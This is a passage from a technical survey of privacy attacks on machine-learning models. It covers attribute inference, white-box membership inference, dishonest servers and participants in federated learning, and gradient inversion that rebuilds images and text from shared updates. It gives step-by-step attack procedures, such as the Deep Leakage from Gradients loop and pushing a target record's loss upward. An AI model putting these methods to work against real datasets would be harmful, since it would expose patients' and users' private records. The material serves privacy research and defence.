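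advantage = ½·[erf(τ/(2√2·σ_S)) − erf(τ/(2√2·σ_D))].

For σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2, the results are:

| Influence τ | Right about members | Right about others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 51.0% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.15 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

When the influence is tiny, the two predictions nearly coincide, so the model doesn't help the attacker infer anyone's value. When it is very large, the predictions are so far apart that errors hardly matter, and the attacker is right about nearly everyone, member or not. With these error spreads, the advantage peaks at 0.16, when the influence is about 2.7. The highest possible advantage with two equally common values is 0.5, reached when the model is exact on members and useless on others.

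Patients fare worst in the table when the influence is 10, because the attacker learns almost everyone's hidden attribute. Yet the advantage is smallest there, because Yeom and colleagues' measure counts only the extra risk that Anna takes on by being in the dataset.

### Turning one attack into the other

An attribute attack can also serve as a membership attack. Given Anna's complete record, the attacker hides her genotype, runs the attribute attack to guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. The TPR is then the share of right guesses among members and the FPR is the share among fresh records, so the membership advantage equals the attribute advantage (Theorem 6).

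Theorem 7 covers the opposite direction, using a membership attack to infer an attribute. The attacker picks one of the attribute's *m* possible values at random, writes it into the record and runs the membership attack. If the attack returns "member", the attacker outputs that value, and otherwise gives no answer. Only one of the *m* values is correct, so the attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by *m*. For a gene with three genotypes, a membership advantage of 0.3 becomes an attribute advantage of 0.1.

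Yeom and colleagues concluded that attribute inference may be harder than membership inference, because converting an attribute attack into a membership attack preserves all of its advantage, while the reverse conversion preserves only a fraction. A defence that limits every attacker's membership advantage therefore limits attribute advantage at least as tightly.

The attacker in Theorem 7 learns even less than that fraction suggests. It is right about members at most one time in *m*, no better than a random guess. Its advantage comes from declining to answer more often about non-members, because each refusal counts as a wrong guess.

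A more practical version tries every value and outputs the most common one that passes the membership test. On the warfarin data it beat Fredrikson and colleagues' attack, by a wide margin when the model overfitted heavily. Yeom and colleagues also tried to infer from Netflix ratings whether a user had rated a particular film. The membership-based attack again did better than the direct one, but no attack worked well. This attack also gives no answer when every value fails the test, so part of its lead may come from giving no answer for non-members rather than from guessing better for members.

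### Why classifiers reveal so little

The warfarin attack targeted a formula that predicts a number. In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the result on models that predict a class, using shopping records, visited locations and images. In the shopping and location data, they hid the 15 most informative yes-or-no fields of each record, generated all 32,768 ways of filling them in, and chose the version that looked most like a member of the training set. The advantage was below 0.01 for every dataset and attack, although membership inference worked on the same models. The attacks did only slightly better when a single field was hidden.

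They traced the failure to the non-members that an attacker has to rule out. In an ordinary membership test, these are other people, whose records usually differ from every member's in many fields. In attribute inference, the attacker must tell Anna's true record from copies of it with a few fields changed. On the location data, which has 467 fields, a loss attack reached an AUC of about 0.7 when the artificial records differed from a member's in 10 fields, but the AUC stayed close to 0.5 when they differed in one to three. Training the attacks on such near copies did not solve the problem.

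Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that exact attribute inference requires being able to tell these near copies apart, if the copies are as plausible as real records. The proof seems to overlook attackers who decline to answer, since the attacker in Theorem 7 can have an advantage without being able to tell the copies apart. But an insurer who wants Anna's HIV status needs the right value, and the experiments suggest that this is hard to infer.

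The attacks did better when an approximate guess was enough. Zhao and colleagues counted a guess as a success if it was no further off than the average random guess, which for 15 fields means at most seven mistakes. This is a low standard, since a random guess meets it half the time. The attacks' advantage reached 0.16 on the location data and was higher for models that overfitted more.

They attribute Yeom and colleagues' success on warfarin to what the attacker knows about the target. An exact dose carries more information than a class label, so it narrows down the hidden attribute further.

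### Are the attacks only imputation?

Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knows the population's patterns. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied attackers who know less. Imputation is the standard statistical practice of filling gaps in a record from its other fields. An attacker with similar records can do this without the target model, so Jayaraman and Evans asked how much more the attacker can infer with access to the model.

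Access to the model added almost nothing to the earlier black-box attacks. In three of four tests on hospital and census data, three of the attacks, including Yeom and colleagues', did no better than always guessing the most common value. The one attack that consistently beat this baseline multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

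Average accuracy can miss the main danger, a confident guess about someone with a rare, sensitive value. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data of a model that predicts surgical procedures. About 28% of the 10,000 were Hispanic, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.28. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients from the same population, and the two attacks on the model combined imputation with signals from the model.

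| Precision among the 100 picks | 5,000 other records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| With black-box access | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| With white-box access | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The white-box attack uses the network's neurons, the units whose outputs feed into its final prediction. The attacker takes the complete records, changes every non-Hispanic entry to Hispanic, and looks for neurons that respond more strongly to the records where the entry was already true. The attacker then scores each target using the ten most closely correlated neurons. An attacker with 5,000 records gains little from access to the model, but with 50 records, white-box access doubles the precision of imputation.

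This still doesn't show that the model leaks its training records. Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients, about 39 on average, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, although the new model had never trained on their records. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 left the neuron attack's precision for members unchanged at 0.49, and its precision for non-members against that model was 0.48. On the census data, this protection raised the attack's precision from 0.85 to 0.88.

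Fredrikson and colleagues had found that differential privacy did hide genotypes. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points better than guessing. But in simulated clinical trials, dosing formulas with ε of 5 or less carried a higher risk of death and other harm than giving everyone the same starting dose, with a relative risk of up to 1.26. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, and it hides a population pattern only if the noise is strong enough to blur the pattern itself, which the warfarin formula needed to be medically useful.

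Jayaraman and Evans agree that a model adds no risk if the attacker could learn the same pattern from public data. They reject the view that statistical inference is never a privacy problem, because many populations have no public data, and someone harmed by a correct guess doesn't care where the pattern came from. Comparing members with non-members measures the risk of Anna contributing her record, while comparing an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't measures the risk of the hospital publishing it. If the model leaks a population pattern, Anna can't prevent that by withholding her record, but the hospital can restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals.

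### Newer baselines and other uses of the term

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recounts how Abowd, of the US Census Bureau, used an attack's precision and recall to argue that the published 2010 census data were highly vulnerable. The attack showed no vulnerability when compared with a baseline of assigning people the majority race or ethnicity.

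Several studies build a baseline into the test. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) examines models that fill gaps in measurements taken over time, and compares the target with a second model that has the same design and settings but different training data. If both models guess the same hidden values, an attacker can't gain by answering badly about non-members, which avoids the weakness in Yeom and colleagues' definition. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) applies a similar check to synthetic data, which are artificial records released in place of real ones. The attacker guesses from the most similar synthetic records, and the baseline comes from separate data that the attacker doesn't use. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) counts an attack as meaningful only if it beats its baseline by a statistically significant margin.

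Averages over everyone can also hide differences between groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) develops attacks aimed at the groups whose attributes are easiest to infer. Unlike most earlier attacks, these don't require the attacker to have a similar dataset or know the frequencies of the hidden values.

Other papers use "attribute inference" for attacks on people who need not be in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (2026) applies it to the person a query describes, such as a new patient whose recommended dose the attacker has seen. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) uses it for inferring a trait unrelated to the model's task from the model's internal representation of an input, such as ethnicity from a model built to recognize eye colour in profile pictures.

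A language model does something similar when it guesses an author's age or home town from a newly written post. It relies on clues in the post and general patterns in how people write, so it can make such guesses about authors whose writing was never in the training data.

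## White-box attacks on finished models, 2018 to 2019

Jayaraman and Evans's white-box attack used the outputs of individual neurons. In 2018 Nasr and colleagues had already tried neuron outputs and found that they added almost nothing to what the model's predictions revealed. Gradients, which an attacker can ordinarily compute only with the parameters, worked better. Nasr and colleagues concluded that even models that generalize well can leak heavily, and that leakage depends on a model's size as well as its generalization gap, though both conclusions need some qualification.

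### Why gradients reveal more than hidden layers

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The first picks out simple features of the input, each later layer combines the outputs of the one before, and the last produces the probabilities. An attacker with the parameters can read every layer's output, so the obvious way to extend a black-box attack is to add the hidden layers' outputs to its input.

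Nasr and colleagues tried this on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and a final layer, trained on CIFAR-100. Using only the final probabilities, as a black-box attacker would, the attack was right 74.6% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. Its accuracy was 74.1% with the outputs of the second-to-last layer instead, 72.9% with those of the third-to-last, and 74.6% with all three together. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is because early layers extract simple features that are much the same for any photograph, whether or not the model was trained on it. Later layers depend more on the training images, but whatever they reveal about membership also shows up in the final probabilities.

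Gradients differ because training acts on them directly. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradients of the records in the batch, and the steps shrink as those gradients approach zero. Training drives only the *average* gradient to zero, and large gradients on individual records could cancel out. But a network with enough parameters to fit every record can bring each record's loss, and therefore its gradient, close to zero. Training does not push the gradients on non-members toward zero in the same way. The gradient also often has millions of entries, while the training set may hold only 50,000 records. Nasr and colleagues argue that a vector this long cannot behave the same way on new records as on the training data.

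In the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. With the usual loss, the entry for the parameter connecting hidden neuron *j* to class *k* is

(p_k − y_k) · h_j,

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class *k*, y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and h_j is the neuron's output. Suppose a model chooses among three procedures and gives Anna's real one 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The differences p − y are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. For Boris, who is not in the data, it gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the differences are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If their hidden outputs are equally large, Boris's gradient is about 21 times as long as Anna's, measured by its *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

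A black-box attacker who knows the true label can also compute p − y, so the last layer's gradient gives a white-box attacker only the h_j as new information. This helps explain why gradients barely improved the attack on AlexNet. The attack reached 75.1% accuracy with the last layer's gradient, and 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.6% with the gradients of the three layers before it. Combining the gradients and outputs of all layers raised accuracy only to 75.18%.

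On the shopping data, Nasr and colleagues tracked the norm of the last-layer gradient during training and found that it decreased only for members. Against AlexNet, the attack worked better on classes where the norms of members and non-members differed more.

### The attack network

The attack is itself a neural network. To test Anna's record, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the record through the model, keeping the output of every layer, and compute the loss from the final probabilities and the right answer.
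2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters of each layer.
3. Pass each of these pieces, along with the right answer itself, to its own small component of the attack network, which reduces it to 64 numbers.
4. Join the results and pass them through an *encoder*, four further layers that end in a single number, the estimated probability that Anna is a member.

The components for layer outputs, the loss and the right answer are small ordinary networks. The gradient components begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same 1,000 filters to one group of numbers after another. For a fully connected layer of the target model, each group holds the gradients for one neuron's incoming connections, so the attack network can learn one set of patterns and detect it in any neuron. Separate components also let the attack network treat early and late layers differently, which Nasr and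 colleagues expected to reduce the amount of data it needs.

Training the attack network takes records whose membership the attacker already knows. The network learns to output 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and its loss is the squared difference from the right value. Half of every batch consists of members, so that the network does not lean towards either answer. For the CIFAR-100 models, the attacker had 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 non-members, and the test used 5,000 other images of each kind. On the shopping and hospital data, too, the attacker knew half of the training set. (The sizes reported for the hospital data cannot all be right. The model trained on 10,000 records and the attacker knew 5,000 of them, which leaves 5,000 for a test that supposedly used 10,000 unknown members.)

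The assumption that an attacker has half of the training records fits a hospital checking its own model before release better than it fits an outsider such as an insurer, who will rarely have that many. Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, object that the assumption departs from most work on membership inference. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, say it reflects the position of an auditor. Nasr and colleagues also trained the attack network for 100 passes through its data and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which tends to make the reported accuracy slightly too high.

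### Results on five models

The image models came from a public collection of trained networks, bearpaw's *pytorch-classification* (2017), so Nasr and colleagues had no influence on their training. Besides AlexNet, they attacked a ResNet and a DenseNet, two newer designs with many more layers. They trained the hospital and shopping models themselves. For comparison, the table also gives the accuracy an attacker would get by answering "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly. This is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy, by Yeom and colleagues' theorem.

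| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | "Member" if the model is right | Black-box attack | Attack with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 99% | 44% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89% | 73% | 58% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 82% | 59% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital stays, Texas | 81.6% | 52% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Shopping | 100% | 80% | 60% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

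Gradients helped in every case, by 5 to 7 points on three of the models, about 1 point on AlexNet and about 2 points on the ResNet. Adding the hidden layers' outputs without gradients never gained more than 0.4 points.

The paper's main example was a DenseNet. The introduction gives the black-box attack's accuracy as 54.5%, which makes the model look nearly safe from attackers without its parameters. With the parameters, accuracy rises to 74.3%. The detailed results put black-box accuracy at 67.7%, which is far more plausible because an attacker could reach 59% just by guessing that every correctly classified example was in the training set. The gain from gradients is then less than 7 points rather than 20. The DenseNet was the most accurate of the three image models, but its training accuracy was still 18 points above its test accuracy, so its leakage is weak evidence about models with almost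 no gap.

On AlexNet, the simple rule beats even the attack with gradients, and on the hospital data it beats the black-box attack. The attack network did not learn this rule, although its inputs, which include the model's probabilities and the right answer, were sufficient to do so. Leino and Fredrikson call the rule the "naive" attack and found that in many cases it works as well as reference models. The black-box figures therefore understate what an attacker can do without the parameters, and part of the apparent gain from gradients may come from comparison with a weak attack. In later tests, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reached 73.7% on a public CIFAR-100 DenseNet with a simple black-box threshold. Theorists also disagree about whether an attacker benefits from having the parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argue in *White-box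 vs Black-box* that black-box attacks can do as well as white-box ones, while Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the best possible attack needs the parameters.

All these accuracies come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, so the attacks would be much less precise in a population with few members. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the attacker can be sure about any one person, and many later researchers judge attacks by their most confident guesses instead.

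### Does model size drive leakage?

The ResNet and the DenseNet had similar generalization gaps, 16 and 18 percentage points, but the attack using gradients was right 64.3% of the time on the ResNet and 74.3% on the DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues concluded that generalization error is the wrong measure of white-box leakage. They attributed the difference in attack accuracy to the models' capacity. The DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and the ResNet 1.7 million, and they argued that the capacity that lets the larger model learn complex tasks also lets it memorize more about its training data.

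The comparison shows that models with similar gaps can leak very different amounts, but it does not show that size is the reason. The two networks also differ in design and in how well they fit their training data. The DenseNet classified every training image correctly, while the ResNet misclassified 11% of them, and a model still has a large gradient on an image it misclassifies. Rahmani and colleagues later found the same pattern among classifiers that shared one architecture, where size cannot explain it. The more accurate of two models with equal gaps usually leaked more.

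AlexNet is a further complication, since it leaked slightly more than the DenseNet even though bearpaw lists it with only 2.5 million parameters. This was presumably because of its 55-point gap between training and test accuracy. bearpaw also lists a DenseNet with 0.77 million parameters and 77% test accuracy. Attacking both DenseNets would have varied size within one family of networks.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, show how easily such comparisons can mislead. They ran a reference-model attack on networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-10. Overall, attack accuracy rose with the generalization gap, but the networks fell into two clusters, and within each cluster attack accuracy fell as the gap grew. Going from the smallest gap to the largest appeared to add 47 percentage points to attack accuracy. When they compared networks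 with the same number of parameters, the estimated increase was 30 points.

Baluta and colleagues also estimated that going from about 13,000 parameters to 1.3 million raised the attack's accuracy by 36 points, from 58% to 94%. With the gap held fixed, the estimated increase was only 8 points. They warn that the lower figure is not the whole effect of size, because larger networks leak partly by having wider gaps. But it is the closer comparison for Nasr and colleagues' claim, which concerns two models with similar gaps. The 8-point estimate suggests that size has some effect of its own, though the networks were much smaller than a DenseNet and the attack was black-box.

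Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, studied a simple case, linear regression with more parameters than training records, on data that follow bell curves. They proved that vulnerability to membership inference rises with the number of parameters, and their experiments with more complex models suggested the same relationship. Extra parameters let a network memorize more, but *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) found that a developer can sometimes reverse the effect with regularization, which makes a model fit its training data less closely. In several cases, a wide network with suitable regularization was both more accurate and less vulnerable than a narrow one.

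### Attacking without known members

Nasr and colleagues also built a version for the unsupervised case, in which the attacker's records include some unidentified members. The attack network stays the same up to the encoder's single output. Since there are no right answers to train on, a *decoder*, a small network with one hidden layer, takes that one number and tries to reconstruct several facts about the record:

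- the model's loss on it
- whether the model's prediction was right
- the probability the model gave to the right answer
- how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the classes
- the norm of the gradient

The attacker trains the encoder and decoder together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. A single number cannot hold all five facts exactly, so the encoder has to capture most of what they have in common. All five tend to differ between members and non-members, so the number should differ too. The attacker then discards the decoder, computes the number for every record under test, and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the records into two groups. With one number per record, this amounts to choosing a threshold. The attacker labels the records in the group with the smaller average gradient norm as members.

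Nasr and colleagues compared this with a white-box version of the reference-model attack, in which the attacker trains the attack network on a reference model and then applies it to the target.

| Model | Clustering | Reference model | With known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75.0% | 70.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet | 63.1% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet | 71.2% | 64.2% | 74.3% |
| Hospital stays | 66.3% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
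| Shopping | 71.0% | 68.2% | 73.4% |

The attacker thus loses at most about 3 points by not knowing any members, which weakens the objection that the main attack assumes too much. However, the clustering attack always divides the records into two groups and labels one as members, even if the collection contains none.

Nasr and colleagues did not test reference models under ideal conditions. They trained only one on the hospital data and one on the shopping data. For CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 images, the target and reference models were each trained on 50,000, so their training sets shared at least 40,000 images.

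Reference models also do badly in white-box attacks for a more basic reason. Leino and Fredrikson point out that two networks with the same design, and even the same training data, generally learn the same features in different places. The neuron that responds to a red background may be the 12th in its layer in one network and the 300th in the other. An attack network trained to use the 12th neuron of a reference model will then use the wrong neuron in the target. Attacks on the final probabilities avoid this problem because the classes come in the same order in every model.

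Cretu and colleagues measured the effect of mismatched neurons on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. An attack on the outputs of the second-to-last layer had an AUC of 0.805 when it learned from known members of the target's training set, and 0.509, close to guessing, when it learned from reference models. When they reordered the reference models' neurons to match the target's, the AUC rose to 0.813. They traced most of the mismatch to the random parameters with which each network starts training. The AUC of an attack on the last layer's gradients fell less, from 0.837 to 0.789, and in a larger network only from 0.655 to 0.643. The attack network can still use the overall size of a gradient when its entries are in the wrong order. Mismatched neurons may therefore account for part of the DenseNet's 7-point difference, but probably not all of it.

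Leino and Fredrikson designed an attack that avoids the mismatch and needs no training records from the target. It looks for features that the model relies on more than it should. In their example, a face-recognition network was trained on one photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. It relied on the background to recognize him in that photograph, but on his face in new ones. It identified him correctly in both cases, so its answers alone would not reveal which photograph it had trained on.

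For a model with a single layer, the attacker trains a *proxy* model on other data from the same population and compares the two models' weights. For a record with features x_1, x_2 and so on, and a given class, the score is

probability of membership = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = Σ (w_i − v_i)·x_i + (b − c).

Here w_i and b are the target's weights and constant term for that class, and v_i and c are the proxy's. Suppose an uncommon medicine has a weight of 1.2 for Anna's procedure in the hospital's model and 0.2 in the proxy. If she takes it (x_i = 1) and the models otherwise agree, z is 1 and the estimated probability is 0.73. Leino and Fredrikson proved that this type of score is the best possible when the features follow bell curves and are independent within each class.

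To attack a deep network, the attacker keeps the target's lower layers and trains only a new top layer on their own data. Both top layers then use the same features in the same order, so the attacker can compare their weights directly. For lower layers, the attacker approximates the rest of the network with a linear formula around each record, and a small extra model combines the evidence from all layers. In the reported experiments, this attack had better accuracy and especially better precision than earlier black-box attacks, and it made some confident identifications even in models whose training and test accuracy differed by less than 2 points. These results are stronger evidence of leakage from well-generalized models than the attack on the DenseNet.

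### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a trained model, which means training it further on new data. A hospital might start from a general medical model and continue training it on the patients of its HIV clinic. Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who has both the general model and the fine-tuned one. The attacker computes a record's layer outputs, losses and gradients in both versions and gives both sets together to each component of the attack network. The network can then detect changes between the versions that separate attacks on each might miss. Nasr and colleagues used the same method, with more versions, to attack federated learning.

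Each model was trained on 60% of its training data and then fine-tuned on the other 40%. The attacker tried to distinguish three groups of records, two at a time: those used in the initial training, those used in fine-tuning, and non-members.

| Model | First stage or non-member | Second stage or non-member | First or second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75.4% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| DenseNet | 74.6% | 71.5% | 63.3% |
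| Hospital stays | 68.4% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Shopping | 73.8% | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The attack exposed both groups of members about as well as it had those of the models trained in one stage. Records from the second stage were slightly harder to detect, possibly because they had affected only one of the two versions. Nasr and colleagues give no results for an attacker who sees only the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much the earlier version helped. The models also overfitted heavily. This DenseNet had a training accuracy of 100% but a test accuracy of 64.3%, compared with a test accuracy of 82% for the downloaded one.

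The last column is hard to apply to the hospital because both stages used records from the same dataset. HIV patients' records would look different from the general data, and an attacker could often tell the two apart without any model. The middle column is the relevant one for Anna, because the attacker has to distinguish her from other HIV patients whose records the clinic never used.

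## Attackers who watch the training, 2018 to 2026

An attacker who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions. In federated learning, the server and every participant get a new version in each round. Nasr and colleagues used these versions to infer membership. Other researchers found that a single round can be enough to recover the training records themselves, because a participant computes its update directly from those records.

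### What the server and a participant see

In each round of federated learning, the hospitals continue training from the server's current parameters, and the server averages the results. In *federated SGD*, each hospital sends its update after a single training step, so the update reveals the gradient of one batch. In *federated averaging*, each hospital takes many steps before sending its update. A hospital that passes twice through 10,000 records in batches of 50 takes 400 steps, and the server receives only their combined effect.

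The server sees every hospital's update separately. A hospital sees only the average, but it can subtract its own contribution, as Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. With two hospitals, the subtraction leaves the other hospital's update. With four, it leaves the combined update of the other three, so the attacker may not be able to tell which of them has Anna's record.

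### Membership inference over many rounds

Nasr and colleagues gave their attack network a record's gradients, losses and layer outputs from five rounds so that it could pick up changes between rounds. The attacker again knew half of the training records. With four participants training a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the attack was 79.2% accurate when run by the server and 72.2% accurate when run by a participant, in tests with equal numbers of members and non-members.

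The server's figure is higher than the 74.3% for the finished DenseNet, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to the repeated updates. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each participant had only 30,000 images while the finished model had 50,000, and models with less training data tend to overfit more. The server did slightly worse than the attack on a finished model on the hospital data (66.4% compared with 68.3%) and the shopping data (72.4% compared with 73.4%). Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes each participant's influence on the model.

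Later rounds revealed much more than early ones. Against AlexNet, the server reached 57.4% accuracy using five rounds between the 5th and the 25th, and 85.1% using five between the 100th and the 300th. Nasr and colleagues explain that a network learns general features first and outliers later. They used five rounds because they had few graphics processors, so an attacker who used every round might do better.

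A participant's attack quickly becomes less accurate as others join. On AlexNet, its accuracy was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five. For four participants, the paper gives 76.7% in one table and 73.1% in another without explaining the difference, but both figures fit the decline. These results may overstate the attack's accuracy. CIFAR-100 has too few images for each participant to have a separate set, so their training sets overlapped, and an image that several of them trained on probably leaves a stronger trace in the average. Melis and colleagues note that some applications of federated learning have thousands or millions of participants.

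### Raising the loss on purpose

A participant can also interfere with the training. To test Anna's record, a dishonest hospital takes a training step in reverse, which raises the loss on it:

new parameters = old parameters + γ × (gradient of the loss on Anna's record),

where γ sets the size of the push. It then uploads the result as if it were an ordinary contribution. If another hospital has Anna's record, its next round of training pulls the loss back down sharply. Otherwise, the gradient on her record keeps growing as the attacker repeats the push. The attacker can do this to many records at once.

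The server can mount a stronger attack because its changes reach the participants undiluted. It can also *isolate* one hospital by withholding the average and letting that hospital continue from its own parameters. The hospital unknowingly trains alone, and its model retains more about its patients.

| Model | Server watches | Server raises the loss | Server isolates | Server does both | Participant watches | Participant raises the loss |
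|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Hospital stays | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Nasr and colleagues tested raising the loss on 100 members and 100 non-members. With so few records, a gain in accuracy of 3 or 4 points could be chance in any one comparison, but accuracy rose in all eight.

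### Words and faces in shared updates

Melis and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can learn what was in a batch from some updates without using an attack network. A text model usually starts with a table that gives each word its own list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training on a batch of text changes only the rows for the words in it, and the gradient for every other row is zero. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore tell which words were in the batch, but not their order.

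This gives a simple membership test, in which the attacker answers "member" if all the words of a known text appear together in some batch. The test never misses a member, but large batches contain so many words that they match other texts by accident. With two participants and a model trained on reviews of doctors, precision was 0.92 for batches of 32 reviews and 0.62 for batches of 512. For records of places people had visited, precision fell from 0.99 with 100 records per batch to 0.62 with 2,000. Nasr and colleagues object that the method needs explicit embeddings, small batches and an update after every batch.

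Melis and colleagues also used updates for property inference. The attacker computes gradients on its own data, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It then applies the classifier to the updates it observes. With a model trained to tell men from women in photographs, the classifier could detect when a particular person's photos entered and left the training data. The attacker needs other photos of that person to do this.

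The attack did not require overfitting. One model classified student reviews as positive or negative, and its accuracy on new reviews was high and still rising. After two passes through the data, the attack already identified the reviewers' gender with an AUC of 0.98.

More participants made property inference harder too. When the attacker looked for a trait in face photographs, the AUC was about 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more joined, though some review writers were still easy to identify among 30 participants. With federated averaging and up to five participants, the attacker could detect the presence of two people's photos but failed with two others.

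### Gradient inversion

*Gradient inversion* is a reconstruction attack that recovers the training records from an update. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the best-known method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker knows the current parameters and has the gradient that a participant computed on a private image, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with random noise as a dummy image, and a random label.
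2. Compute the gradient that this image and label would produce.
3. Measure its distance from the real gradient, as the sum of the squared differences between their entries.
4. Adjust the dummy image and label to reduce that distance, and repeat from step 2.

This attack reverses ordinary training by keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the data. Zhu and colleagues used it to recover digits, small photographs and faces that were almost identical to the originals, with only a few stray pixels. For text, they adjusted embeddings instead of pixels and then looked up the nearest word for each. After 30 steps, the attack recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word.

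A single fully connected layer shows why a gradient can contain the input. Suppose neuron *j* in the first layer computes

z_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + b_j

from the fields x_1, x_2 and so on of one patient's record. Write δ_j for the rate at which the loss changes with z_j. The gradient entry for the weight w_ji is then δ_j·x_i, and the entry for the constant b_j is δ_j. Dividing the first by the second gives x_i. Say Anna is 62, takes three medicines and stayed four days, and δ_j is 0.3. The gradient entries for the weights are 18.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and the entry for the constant is 0.3. Division returns 62, 3 and 4. The attacker needs only one neuron whose δ_j is not zero.

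In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that an attacker can recover the input in this way from any fully connected network. They traced the basic observation to work from 2017 on single neurons and linear layers. The last layer also reveals the label, because the factor p_k − y_k in its gradient is negative only for the correct class.

With two patients in the batch, the division returns a mixture. If Boris is 40, takes one medicine, stayed ten days and has a δ_j of 0.1, it gives 56.5 years, 2.5 medicines and 5.5 days, which is three quarters Anna and one quarter Boris. Another neuron mixes them in different proportions. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) use these mixtures to restrict the search for the original images, which substantially improved the reconstructions in some settings. They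 also note that an attacker can usually work out the batch size from the number of independent mixtures if no noise has been added to the gradient.

### From toy networks to trained ones

Zhu and colleagues tested their attack under favourable conditions. They attacked networks with random parameters, as at the start of training, and replaced some standard components with smoother ones that made the optimization possible. The attack worked on batches of up to eight images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. When Geiping and colleagues tried this kind of attack on a trained ResNet, it failed completely.

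As a network learns, its gradients shrink, but their direction still depends on the image. Geiping and colleagues therefore compared only the direction of the observed gradient with that of the gradient produced by the reconstructed image, and added a penalty for images that are not smooth. With one image per update and a known label, they recovered recognizable photographs from a trained network of 152 layers. Two photographs of fish were recovered clearly, but almost nothing was recovered of one of a black swan, and objects often appeared in the wrong place or twice. The reconstructions also tended to show features typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a grouse, so some of their detail may come from what the model learned about birds in general rather than from the private photograph.

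Most reconstructions from a batch of 100 small images were unrecognizable, but a few clearly showed the original object. Averaging over 100 people therefore doesn't protect them all equally, and a participant can't easily know beforehand whose image will be exposed.

### Text in current language models

Text is easier to recover from large batches. In a language model, each column of certain gradients is a mixture of the embeddings of the words in the batch. If the batch has fewer words than an embedding has entries, these mixtures fill only part of the embedding space, and words that aren't in the batch almost always lie outside that part. *DAGER* (2024) tests each word in the model's vocabulary to see whether it lies inside. If the model reads from left to right, the attack can then rebuild the sentences word by word.

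The test depends on precise gradients, and rounding or noise can spoil it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a gradual search for embeddings as close as possible to the right part of the space. The paper measured success with ROUGE-1, which scores how many single words the recovered and original texts share, regardless of order. On a four-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, the attack scored above 70% with a level of gradient noise at which *DAGER* recovered almost nothing. It scored 60% on batches of up to 16 passages in a smaller model that reads in both directions, where word-by-word recovery is not feasible.

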